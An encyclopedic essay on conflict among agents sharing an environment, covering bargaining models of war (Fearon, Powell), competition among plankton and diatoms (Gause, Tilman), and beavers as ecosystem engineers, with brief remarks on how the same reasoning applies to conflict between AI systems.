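# Conflict between agents who share an environment and want different things from it

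## How a shared environment sets agents against each other

Agents that share an environment use the same land, water, air, energy and matter, and each changes some of it while getting what it needs. They come into conflict when a change that suits one leaves another worse off. The agents may be people, companies, states, animals, plants or computer systems. Ecologists, economists and political scientists all study such conflicts, each in their own terms. Some conflicts end in fighting and some in a treaty, and in many, one party disappears without a fight.

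For example, a farmer on the north bank of a wetland might want to drain it to grow barley, while the owner of a duck shoot on the south bank wants to keep it covered by half a metre of water. Neither bears the other a grudge, but their aims conflict because the wetland can't be drained and flooded at the same time.

The farmer's *goal* is a dry basin. A goal is the state of the world that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the agent has it in mind, so a tree that grows its leaves into the light has a goal too. The two neighbours have a *conflict of interest* because one can get more of what they want only if the other gets less. If the shoot owner blocks the drainage ditch by night and the farmer smashes the dam, they are in *open conflict*, in which agents use resources or risk harm to act against each other, in ways that range from sabotage to killing. Once the water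 is gone, the ducks have suffered *displacement*, which means that, even without being attacked, they have lost what they need because another agent used it up, occupied it or altered it.

*Conflict*, an encyclopedia article by Murray, North and colleagues, restates the economist Kenneth Boulding's 1962 definition: conflict is competition in which both parties know that their potential positions are incompatible, and each has a strong drive to take a position that clashes with the other's interests. A position can be a place on the map, a role, or the possession of an object. Because the definition requires awareness, it excludes ducks and two saplings under one gap in the canopy. The term "conflict of interest" is useful for such cases because it does not require awareness.

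What happens next depends partly on the parties' awareness of the incompatibility. It may come to nothing if no party cares much about it, and it may grow if each party reads the other's moves as threats. Boulding described the second pattern as a reaction process, in which one side's move changes the other's situation, the other moves in turn, and so on. The farmer deepens the ditch, the shoot owner raises the dam, and each takes the other's work as proof of bad intent. Conflict can also start with hostility. Bartos and Wehr, in *Understanding Conflict*, trace conflict to incompatible goals, hostility, or both. Between the farmer and the shoot owner, the incompatible goals come first and any hostility follows.

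### Using up, occupying, altering

The simplest way for one agent to hinder another is to use up something they both need. Water that the farmer pumps onto the barley is no longer there for the ducks. Water, grazing, fish and fuel are *rival resources*, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for others. Ecologists call the result exploitative competition. *Interspecific Competition*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas, adds that the resource must be in short supply, so two herds that drink from a great river do not compete for water. When a resource is scarce, agents can compete for it without ever meeting.

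An agent can also shut others out by occupying a place. A car park on the wetland would use no water but would leave no room for barley or ducks. Barnacles on a rock exclude other barnacles in the same way. NC State's *Competition*, a textbook chapter, calls this preemptive competition when the occupants cannot move, and distinguishes it from territorial competition, in which an animal actively defends a space against others. In either case the resource may be intact, so another agent can move in if the occupant leaves.

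Changes to a shared environment can be hard to undo. A farmer's drainage ditch changes the soil, the plants and the insects, and the land may stay dry long after the farmer has sold it. Biologists use the term *niche construction* when organisms alter an environment in ways that change the conditions of life for themselves and others. Many plants, for example, release chemicals that stunt or kill the plants around them. Macmillan's *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* reports a hypothesis from researchers in Australia that the flammable oils in some eucalyptus leaves are an adaptation that encourages frequent fires, which kill the seedlings of competitors. An alteration can have effects well beyond the ground the agent occupies, and it can harm some agents while helping others, as when a flood ruins a barley field but creates a pond for ducks.

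A single act may occupy, alter, and deplete a shared environment at once, as when a farmer ploughs a meadow and starts to use up the nutrients in its soil.

Conflict also depends on whether the parties can divide what they disagree about. They can split a hundred hectares along any line they like, but the water level in an open basin is the same for everyone whose land it touches. Similarly, countries that would prefer different global temperatures share one atmosphere. Whether something can be divided depends partly on engineering. A dyke across the middle of the wetland would allow two water levels, and the parties would then have to agree on where to put it.

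Agents can compromise on a condition they share. The neighbours, for example, can set the water at any height between the two they want. But the compromise may be worth little to either of them, because at twenty centimetres the barley rots and the ducks go elsewhere.

### Alike and in conflict, different and at peace

Agents with identical tastes can still have conflicting interests. If two farmers each want the whole of a wetland for their own barley, no scheme for mixed use will help them, because both want every part of it. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019), a computer-science paper, gives two agents competing to consume one resource as a simple example of conflict.

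Two perfect copies of a computer program can conflict if each is instructed to "get land for me." The word "me" refers to a different owner in each copy, so each copy tries to hold the land instead of the other. Their goals are different, even though the same words describe both. Agents who want the same state of the world, whoever brings it about, have no conflict of interest over it, though they may still quarrel about the means.

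Wanting different things often prevents conflict. Someone who cuts hay in July and someone who shoots ducks in December can use the same meadow, and herders and farmers in parts of Africa have long shared land by season. Differences also make trade possible. If the wetland is worth 40 to its owner and 90 to the neighbour, a sale at any price between 40 and 90 leaves both better off, whereas neither would gain from a sale if it were worth the same to both. In his part of the encyclopedia article, North follows Boulding in calling a situation where both can gain a "trading set" and one where one gains at the other's expense a "conflict set". He adds that the trading set includes a conflict over the price.

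Game theorists call such a mix of common and opposed interests a mixed-motive setting. It lies between full cooperation, where what is good for one agent is equally good for the others, and full competition, where what is good for one is always bad for the rest. Nearly all dealings between people are mixed-motive, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings*. One of its examples is a group of people who fish the same lake to feed their families. Each wants a bigger catch, but they all want there to be fish next year.

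Agents with quite different final aims can still come into conflict, because they may need the same land and energy to achieve those aims. Writers on AI call this thesis instrumental convergence.

### The deal that both sides would prefer

A conflict of interest gives each side a reason to want more, but that alone is not a reason to fight. Fighting uses up resources, and the two sides could have kept those resources by agreeing beforehand to whatever division the fight produces. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the question of why they fight anyway as the central puzzle about war, and builds a small model of it that applies to any two parties who can either bargain or fight.

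Suppose A and B dispute a tract of land worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 10 from fighting, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will accept any share worth at least 50, and B will accept any share worth at least 30, which leaves at most 70 for A. Both would rather divide the land than fight if A's share is worth more than 50 and less than 70.

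That interval is the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In general, if the land is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war has a cost of *a* to A and *b* to B, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so the range has some width whenever war costs anything. Even when victory would bring one side more than the fighting costs it, that side would prefer some deal to war.

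Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither party likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the land at least as gladly as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the parties can divide the thing as finely as they please. The wetland compromise that suits nobody breaks the second assumption if the parties can bargain only over the water level, because getting half of what it asked for is worth much less to each side than half the value of getting it all. Money can solve this problem, since the farmer can have the basin dry and pay the shoot owner for the loss of the ducks.

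The model does not guarantee a fair division. If A holds 30 of the 100 today, A can credibly threaten war, since A expects 50 from it, and B does better to concede some land than to fight. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's position exactly, A will ask for 70 and get it. If A's chance of victory rises to 0.95, A expects 85 from war, and B expects 5 − 10, or −5. B would then rather give up all the land than fight, so the bargaining range runs from 85 to 100. Both sides can therefore act rationally and reach a peace that leaves B with nothing.

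This is one reason to distinguish displacement from open conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the hazards of many AI systems interacting, uses "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another available outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none. The war between A and B fits this definition because it leaves them with 50 and 30 on average when they could have had 60 and 40. The peace in which A takes everything does not fit, because it wastes nothing, even though B loses the land.

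### Why bargaining fails anyway

Real parties do fight, so something must keep them from finding or keeping a deal inside the range. One possible cause is *private information*, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.65 chance. A now holds out for 50 and B for 55, so no division of land worth 100 can satisfy both.

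Fearon thought that this explanation, as scholars usually gave it, was incomplete. Two parties who both dread the damage of war have good reason to pool what they know and agree on an estimate, but they don't, because each also wants a better share. If A asks whether B would fight over a given demand, B has every reason to say yes, true or not, so A learns nothing from the answer. To be believed, B has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can themselves start the war.

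A may then knowingly risk war. Suppose A is unsure whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B will concede up to 70 if the cost is 10, and up to 90 if it is 30. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the cost is 30, demanding 90 brings A an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78, where 50 is A's payoff from war. Demanding 70 brings a certain 70. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 30 per cent chance of a war that neither side wanted.

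Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about Russian weaknesses in the region and about the Japanese army. But Russia would not have believed a mere claim that Japan could win, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

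Private information explains long wars less well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that after a few years of civil war each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do, yet they keep fighting. He also thought the theory fitted 1939 badly. Britain had been uncertain about Hitler's aims for years, and it became more willing to fight as it learned that he was an opponent it would not satisfy.

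Powell put more weight on the *commitment problem*, in which the parties cannot settle because one side cannot bind itself to keep the agreement later. Suppose the disputed land yields a crop worth 100 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war takes every crop from then on. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.9 chance next year. War again costs each side 10. If B attacks this year, B expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, and A expects 50. Both would do better under a deal that gave B 70 and A 30 each year, for totals of 140 and 60.

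It will not hold, because next year A can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from war and will not settle for 30. B can therefore count on 20 at most in the second year. Even if A gave up the entire first crop, B would end with no more than 120, so B attacks at once for 130, even though it knows exactly what A wants and how strong A is. As Fearon stressed, a declining party in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later attack. The same logic suggests that the rising party might prevent war by giving up part of its new strength in advance, where that is possible.

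Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts faster than the savings from peace can cover. In the example, what A can secure by fighting rises by 30 from one year to the next, from 50 to 80, while avoiding war saves only 20.

An advantage in striking first can also leave no division that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A wins with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 when B attacks first, A needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 45 to leave A alone. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, and so make every other obstacle to agreement worse.

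Fearon found the remaining explanation on his list, *indivisible stakes*, the least convincing. If a stake cannot be split, there may be no division inside the bargaining range. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, for example, and the dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian war. But parties can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate building contracts. Fearon suspected that when states refuse such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the stake.

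Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a wasteful one. If A and B cannot split their land, they can instead spin a wheel that gives A all of it with probability 0.6 and B all of it with probability 0.4. Before the spin, A's prospects are worth 60 and B's 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war, so both prefer the spin to war. But if B loses the spin, B has nothing, and a war would still be worth 30. Unless something compels B to honour the result, B will fight, and A can foresee that. Powell compared the case to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

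The argument is persuasive where the parties have a lottery they both trust. Jesse Clifton applies Fearon's scheme to future AI systems and uses the same reasoning about a holy site that two countries claim. But the full list of causes in Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* separately includes stakes that the parties can neither divide nor randomise. Clifton also adds miscoordination, in which each side commits to a demand before knowing the other's, and the demands turn out to be incompatible. Some agents may not even consider conflict a loss. If an agent values harm to its rival as an end in itself, that harm offsets part of its own losses from fighting, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict.

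Peace has costs too. If A and B must each spend 15 on guards for as long as both remain, peace leaves 70 of the 100 to share. A victor could dismiss the guards. If war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, a total of 80, no division of the 70 gives both as much as war would. Powell described this as a separate mechanism, and UC San Diego's *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, lists "costs of peace" beside private information, indivisibility and the difficulty of keeping promises over time.

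The model applies to fewer conflicts than its simplicity suggests. Fearon set aside leaders whose biases make them misjudge the losses a war would bring, and leaders who enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The model also assumes two parties who can make each other offers, which animals such as barnacles and ducks cannot do.

### Four questions

Whether a conflict of interest leads to displacement, fighting or a settlement depends largely on several factors, including whether the parties can divide what they both want or, if they can't, pay for it, take turns using it or build a dyke through it. It also depends on whether they can make an agreement and keep it. For that they need a way to communicate and a reason to honour the terms once circumstances have changed, such as a court or the prospect of dealing with the same neighbour for years to come.

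Inequality in power determines who bears the loss, and others may not bother to bargain with a party that poses no threat. It does not by itself make war more likely, since a very weak party may yield without a fight.

The last is whether either side's goal is *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. A satiable goal leaves much more room for a deal, though it can still ruin a neighbour who has only that limited amount. In the earlier example, the land was worth 100, A's chance of victory was 0.6 and the costs were 10. If A needs only 40 of the 100 hectares to be completely content, and its contentment rises evenly up to that point, war still gives it a 0.6 chance of complete contentment. After the cost, that chance is worth half of complete contentment, which A could get for certain from 20 hectares. B's position has not changed, so the range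 of acceptable deals now runs from 20 to 70 hectares for A, instead of from 50 to 70.

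## Two species living on one food supply

One population of single-celled animals in a glass tube can eliminate another just by eating the food they share, though neither knows that a rival exists. Unlike the farmer and the shoot owner, they can't make each other an offer. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Gause tested whether two species could live together for long on a single food supply that he topped up to the same level every day. He used *Paramecium caudatum* and the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*, which both swim in water and eat bacteria.

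### Gause's tubes

Gause put 20 animals of one species, or 20 of each, into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria. The bacteria did not multiply in the solution, so the animals had only the food he gave them. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge until the animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in a fresh dose. Every other day he also rinsed the animals in clean salt solution to keep their waste from building up. To track the populations, he took out a tenth of the liquid each day, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. This daily removal affected the results.

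Alone in a tube, each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off. In the series with the least food, *P. caudatum* levelled off at a total volume of 64 units and *P. aurelia* at 105. When Gause doubled the bacteria, these volumes roughly doubled, to 137 and 195, so food was limiting the populations.

When the two shared a tube, both grew for about five days. At the start, *P. caudatum* did slightly better than it had alone. By the fifth day the tube held about 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* (25 × 1.64 + 65), almost exactly what the tube could support. After that, one species could grow only if the other declined. The daily sample contained 24 *P. caudatum* on day 4, 3 on day 15 and none on day 16, when it contained 220 *P. aurelia*.

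The tables at the back of *The Struggle for Existence* don't fully support Gause's claim that one species always displaced the other entirely. In the tubes with twice the bacteria, the sample on day 16 still held 9 *P. caudatum* beside 294 *P. aurelia*. In an earlier series, which used a less suitable salt solution, 20 *P. caudatum* were left beside 350 *P. aurelia* after 25 days. *P. caudatum* was losing ground in all three series, but two ended before it had gone. In the third, its count reached zero, but only a tenth of the liquid was sampled, so some could have remained.

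Daily sampling explains how *P. aurelia* could replace *P. caudatum* in a tube that was already full. Each sample removed a tenth of both populations, which freed a little food, and both species multiplied again. With plenty of food, *P. aurelia* could grow at a rate of 1.12 a day and *P. caudatum* at only 0.79, so each day *P. aurelia* replaced its own losses and some of *P. caudatum*'s.

The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off products that held *P. caudatum* back. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population* that, in experiments without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* coped better with accumulated waste. Which species had the advantage depended on whether food or waste limited them more.

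### The species that can live on least

Gause's explanation relied on growth rates, but the faster-growing species does not always win. In *Resources*, Tilman (1980) proposed a more mechanistic model, in which competitors affect each other only through the resource they both consume. The model uses three numbers for each species, and an experimenter can measure all of them without putting the competitors together.

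Let *R* be the concentration of the resource in the water. A species grows at the rate *rR*/(*K* + *R*), where *r* is its fastest possible growth rate and *K* is the concentration at which it grows half as fast as that. It also loses a fraction *m* of its population each day to death, predators or the outflow of water. The population holds steady when growth equals loss:

*rR*/(*K* + *R*) = *m*, which gives *R* = *Km*/(*r* − *m*).

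Ecologists write this concentration as *R*\*. The population grows when the food concentration is above *R*\* and shrinks when it is below. If *r* is smaller than *m*, the species dies out no matter how much food there is.

Suppose two species each lose 0.25 of their population a day. Species 1 has *r* = 1.0 and *K* = 4, so its *R*\* is 4 × 0.25/0.75 = 1.33. Species 2 has *r* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.8, so its *R*\* is 0.8 × 0.25/0.35 = 0.57. The table gives their growth per day, after losses, as the resource runs down.

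| Resource level | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.33 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.57 | −0.125 | 0 |

At first food is plentiful and species 1 pulls ahead. But as both populations grow, they eat the food down to 1.33, where species 1 can only replace its losses. Species 2 is still growing, so the food level keeps falling until it reaches 0.57. At that level species 1 loses half its population every five and a half days, and a million cells would dwindle to one in about 110 days. Species 2 displaces species 1 only by eating the food they share.

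More food would not save species 1. If the experimenter doubles the supply, species 2 multiplies until it has brought the resource back down to 0.57, and the extra food becomes extra cells of species 2. The model sets no size at which a population stops multiplying. If species 2 did stop at some fixed number, a generous supply could leave the resource above 1.33, and species 1 could live on what was left.

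A higher death rate can reverse the result. If both species die at a rate of 0.5 a day, each has an *R*\* of 4 and neither has an advantage. At 0.55 a day, species 1 needs a food level of 4.9 and species 2 needs 8.8, so the fast grower wins. A predator that eats both species without preference can therefore change which one survives.

Gause's results roughly fit this account, except for the speed of displacement. In his equations, growth is proportional to the share of the food that is unused. With a tenth of the animals removed each day, his growth rates imply that *P. aurelia* could maintain its numbers when about 9 per cent of the food was unused, while *P. caudatum* needed about 13 per cent. On these figures, *P. caudatum* should have declined by about 3 per cent a day, but in the samples it fell by about 17 per cent a day. Gause left the speed as an open problem. Harm from the bacterium's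 products may account for some of the gap.

### Diatoms, phosphate and silicate

The best early tests of the model used diatoms, single-celled algae that build glassy shells and so need silicate as well as the phosphate that all algae need. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports experiments in which *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* competed for silicate at temperatures from 8 to 24°C. From separate measurements of each species' growth on silicate, the model correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and the reverse above it. This is stronger evidence than Gause had for his equations, because he had adjusted some of the coefficients to fit the mixed cultures that the equations were meant to explain.

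Two nutrients can support two species. In 1977 Tilman grew *Asterionella* with another freshwater diatom, *Cyclotella*, in experiments that Sommer (1994) credits with giving momentum to this field. *Asterionella* needs less phosphate than *Cyclotella* but more silicate. When both ran short of the same nutrient, the species that needed less of it displaced the other. They coexisted at intermediate ratios of the two nutrients, where *Asterionella* ran short of silicate and *Cyclotella* ran short of phosphate. Each then stopped growing before it had used up the nutrient that limited the other.

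Sommer (1983), in *Algal Nutrient Competition in Continuous Culture*, tried this with whole communities. He put 10 litres of water from Lake Constance, with all the algae in it, into a 20-litre vessel. Fresh nutrient solution flowed in at 30 per cent of the vessel's volume a day, and the mixture flowed out at the same rate. He kept phosphate constant, used six levels of silicate, and ran each level twice with water samples whose species differed as much as possible.

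Small, fast-growing algae bloomed in the early weeks and then declined, much as species 1 does in the example. After three to six weeks, one or two species, or three in one case, made up nearly all of what was left. The survivor at the lowest silicate level was *Mougeotia*, a green alga that builds no glass shell. The diatom *Synedra acus* outcompeted the others at the highest silicate level, where only phosphate was in short supply. A green alga usually lived alongside a diatom at intermediate silicate levels, where both nutrients were scarce.

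The starting numbers did not affect which species survived. At one silicate level, *Asterionella* made up 65 per cent of the algae at the start of one run and was too rare to detect at the start of the other. It was one of the two survivors both times, though the second run took six weeks instead of three. Starting with greater numbers does little to help a species in such a vessel if a competitor can live on less.

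One result did not fit the model, which allows only one best competitor for silicate at a given rate of outflow. *Synedra acus* beat *Asterionella* at low and high silicate, but *Asterionella* did better at intermediate levels. Sommer suggested that severe silicate shortage kills *Asterionella* cells outright. If so, *m* differs between species, whereas the simple calculation assumes it is the same for all of them.

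### What lets competitors coexist

A second nutrient is one of many things that can let two competitors coexist. The ecologist Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) sorts these by their effects. *Stabilising* mechanisms make each species limit its own growth more than its rival's, so a species that becomes rare has an advantage and recovers. *Equalising* mechanisms make the competitors more evenly matched. On their own they slow displacement without preventing it, but with them a weak stabilising mechanism may be enough for coexistence.

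The diatoms show how stabilising works. If *Asterionella* becomes more common, it uses more silicate, and the shortage hurts *Asterionella* more than *Cyclotella*. Gause's animals could share a tube in a similar way. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* died out when kept with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but survived with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

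Researchers can separate the two effects by studying evenly matched competitors. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation in the light spectrum* describes an experiment with two kinds of plankton, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, whose *R*\* values for phosphorus were almost the same. If only phosphorus had mattered, their proportions should have drifted at random, as happened in an older experiment with two bacteria that needed the same amino acid. Instead, cultures that started with very different proportions all settled at the same mixture. The two species were using different colours of light, so nutrients were not the only resource that affected the outcome.

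Changes in the food supply over time can also keep both competitors alive. In the worked example, species 1 grows faster when the resource is above 4, and species 2 grows faster when it is below 4. If food arrives in bursts, each species has the advantage some of the time, and with the right pattern of bursts neither displaces the other. The competitors may also cause the fluctuations themselves. *Coexistence of two microbial populations competing for a renewable resource in a non-predator-prey system* notes that two predators can live on a single prey species in mathematical models, because the prey breeds and all three populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Gause's bacteria could not breed, so his competitors could not coexist in this way.

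### The paradox of the plankton

The rule that complete competitors cannot coexist became known as the *competitive exclusion principle*. It implies that a uniform and constant environment can support no more species than it has resources in short supply. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that plankton seem to break the rule. Dozens of species of algae can float in the same small volume of water, though they all need light and much the same few nutrients. He called this the paradox of the plankton.

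Tilman's two-nutrient result offered one explanation for coexistence, but Sommer thought it explained little of what he saw in Lake Constance. Even in his vessel the losing species took three to six weeks to disappear, and conditions in a lake at that latitude rarely stay the same for that long. The weather changes and favors a different species before the first has displaced its competitor. On this view, the exclusion principle correctly describes the outcome the community is moving toward, but the community almost never reaches it.

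A more basic objection is that algae in the open sea may hardly compete at all. Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion*, argue that the cells usually drift too far apart for one to take nutrients from the water around another. In their model, which also includes the tiny animals that graze on algae, a range of cell sizes persists. They are surely right that cells are more spread out in the sea than in a crowded flask. But distance alone doesn't rule out Tilman's mechanism, which only requires that cells draw on the same mixed water and together lower its nutrient level.

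The *R*\* model has done well in laboratories. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities under selection* cites one review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported the model's predictions, and another in which 23 of 25 studies of algae gave strong support. The model has also been tested on bacteria, animal plankton and land plants (Brauer, Stomp and Huisman, 2012). But these were mostly controlled experiments, with conditions chosen so that a known resource would run short. Researchers know much less about how well *R*\* predicts the winner in natural communities, where conditions keep changing. There are many possible explanations for coexistence, and Tilman thought the difficulty was finding out which of them apply in a real place, such as a hectare of rainforest with hundreds of plant species and thousands of insect species.

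## Beavers and the people who live in the valleys they flood

A beaver can harm or help hundreds of other species by rebuilding the place they live in, whereas Gause's single-celled animals harmed each other mostly by eating. The beaver lays branches, mud and stones across a stream, and a pond forms behind the dam. If the pond is deep enough, it covers the entrance to the beaver's lodge or burrow and keeps predators out. The pond also lets the beaver swim, rather than walk, to the trees whose bark and twigs it eats.

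Deep, still water is a beaver's goal in the same sense that light is a tree's, and the beaver does not need to have a pond in mind to pursue it. The Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson found that captive beavers would pile material onto a loudspeaker that played the sound of running water. A leaking dam makes the same sound, so beavers that respond to it tend to keep their ponds full.

### What a dam changes

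The water behind a beaver dam rises until it flows over, around or through the dam as fast as the stream brings it in. The flatter the valley, the more land it floods. Raising the water by half a metre floods a strip 10 metres wide where the ground rises 1 metre in every 20, and 250 metres wide where it rises 1 metre in every 500. Water also soaks into the soil beyond the pond and backs up into field drains, so a farmer can lose a crop on land that is never flooded.

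Slow water drops the mud and sand it carries. In 2018 Puttock and colleagues at the University of Exeter reported that 13 beaver ponds on one small stream in Devon held about 100 tonnes of sediment, much of it soil from the farmland upstream. The sediment gradually fills a pond. If the beavers leave and the dam breaks, grasses and sedges grow on the exposed mud.

Most trees die when their roots stand in water for long. At Studland in Dorset, beavers turned part of a dense wood into wetland in about a year, according to the National Trust's *One year on from first wild release in England* (2026). *Surveying botanical and ecological change in Cropton Forest beaver introduction trial* (Baker, 2026) shows a beaver wetland where dense birch woodland once stood. Other plants then grow there. At a site in Tayside, the average number of plant species in a plot rose by 46 per cent in the 12 years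 after beavers arrived (Law and colleagues, 2017).

Frogs, dragonflies and ducks generally gain from a new pond, while insects that need fast water over clean stones lose their habitat. Fish can gain or lose, because ponds give young fish food and shelter, but a dam can stop adults from reaching the gravel where they spawn, and silt can smother the gravel. In a review of the research, Kemp and colleagues (2012) found more mentions of benefits to fish than of harm, though many of the claims on both sides were speculation. In Knapdale Forest in western Scotland, a chain of dams stands on a short stream where sea trout breed. The *Beaver Management Report* for the year to March 2025, from Scotland's nature agency, NatureScot, describes trials there in which people cut notches in the dams and deepened the channels around them when the trout were migrating. The agency was still monitoring whether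 this helped.

### Engineers and niche constructors

The ecologists Jones, Lawton and Shachak introduced the term *ecosystem engineer* in *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers* (1994) for an organism that changes the supply of resources to other species by altering the physical state of living or non-living material. Some engineers do this with their own bodies, as a tree does when it shades the ground. Beavers do it by turning trees into dams. Eating another species' food does not count as engineering, so Gause's animals were competitors but not engineers.

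Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, were more interested in evolution. An organism that changes its surroundings can also change which traits help it and its descendants to survive. A beaver, for example, gains more from swimming well in a valley full of ponds than beside a shallow stream. Young beavers may take over their parents' pond, which the book treats as a second kind of inheritance alongside genes. Dams can last far longer than the animals that built them. The ecologist Carol Johnston compared a map of Michigan beaver dams published in 1868 with recent images and could still make out almost three-quarters of the dams and ponds.

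Biologists mostly accept these facts but disagree about whether evolutionary theory has to change to accommodate them. In a 2014 exchange in *Nature*, Laland and colleagues argued that it does. Natural selection adapts beavers to ponds, but beavers also alter their valleys to suit their own needs, so they considered a theory that counts only selection as a cause of the match incomplete. Wray, Hoekstra and colleagues replied that biologists have studied such feedback since Darwin, whose last book was about how earthworms change the soil. They also saw no reason to give it more weight than many other processes that affect evolution. Richard Dawkins had made a related objection in 2004, arguing that selection favours genes for building good dams because the builders benefit, and that a dam is a product of the beaver's genes in much the same way as the beaver's teeth are.

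The two sides differ partly over what counts as a cause. If natural selection produced dam building, critics can treat everything the dam does as a further effect of selection. Supporters reply that the dam then alters selection, so neither the dam nor selection comes first. They also point to mathematical models in which a population keeps evolving in one direction for generations after the behaviour that started the change has stopped, because the altered environment persists. Those models use ordinary population genetics, which favours the critics on whether biology needs a new theory, though the idea of niche construction may still lead researchers to look for delays they would otherwise miss.

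### Tierra del Fuego: forest that doesn't grow back

In 1946 Argentina released about 20 Canadian beavers on the main island of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to start a fur trade, but the trade remained small. With plenty of streams and no wolves or bears, the beavers spread across the island, swam to neighbouring ones and had reached the mainland by the 1990s. Population estimates range from tens of thousands to more than 100,000.

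North American willows and aspens often sprout again from the stump after a beaver fells them. The southern beeches of Tierra del Fuego rarely do, and their seedlings grow poorly in the wet meadows that old ponds leave behind. Anderson and colleagues (2009) compared the two continents and found that beavers affected streams in similar ways, but their effects on the forest lasted longer in the south. Beavers have killed tens of thousands of hectares of forest there. On Navarino Island, their ponds have benefited other introduced animals by providing habitat for muskrats, which are food for American mink that also eat native birds.

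Argentina and Chile agreed in 2008 to try to eradicate the beavers and restore the forests. A feasibility study that year estimated the cost at more than 30 million US dollars. Trappers would have to find every animal, even in remote valleys, because a few survivors could start a new population, as the first 20 beavers did. They would also have to clear neighbouring valleys at roughly the same time, or young beavers would soon move back in. Argentina began trial removals in 2016. People who would settle for fewer beavers could trap only where the damage is worst, but they would have to pay for trapping indefinitely.

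### Arctic Alaska: ponds on frozen ground

Beavers are also spreading north into the Alaskan tundra. Tape and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding beaver pond distribution in Arctic Alaska, 1949 to 2019*, found no beaver ponds in aerial photographs from around 1950 and more than 11,000 in recent satellite images. In most areas the number had doubled since about 2003. A warmer climate, more shrubs to eat and less trapping may all have helped, but it is hard to tell how much each did.

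Much of the ground there is permafrost, which stays frozen all year. A pond that is too deep to freeze to the bottom keeps the ground beneath it warmer through the winter. If that ground contains a lot of ice, it sinks as the ice melts, which deepens the pond and warms more ground. Breaking the dam can drain the pond, but it doesn't restore the lost ice. Microbes in the thawed soil also break down old plant remains and release carbon dioxide and methane.

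Jones and colleagues (2020) studied 100 square kilometres near the town of Kotzebue, where the number of beaver dams rose from 2 in 2002 to 98 in 2019. The area of surface water grew by about 8 per cent, and beavers accounted for roughly two-thirds of that growth. Some people in nearby Iñupiat communities, who fish and travel by boat on these streams, worry about blocked channels, lost fish and dirty drinking water. But the ponds may give some fish a place to spend the winter, when the region's shallow streams freeze solid.

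### Britain: protection and licensed killing

People hunted the Eurasian beaver to extinction in Britain about four centuries ago. In 2006 observers confirmed that beavers were living wild at Bridge of Earn in Tayside, and in 2019 Scotland gave the species legal protection. By 2024 Scotland was thought to have more than 2,000, according to MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site. In 2025 the magazine Countryfile gave an estimate of 500 for England. That may be too low, since a canoe survey found 51 territories in the catchment of the River Stour in Kent, and Beaver Trust's *New insights on wild beaver populations in Kent and Devon* estimates that the county has hundreds of beavers.

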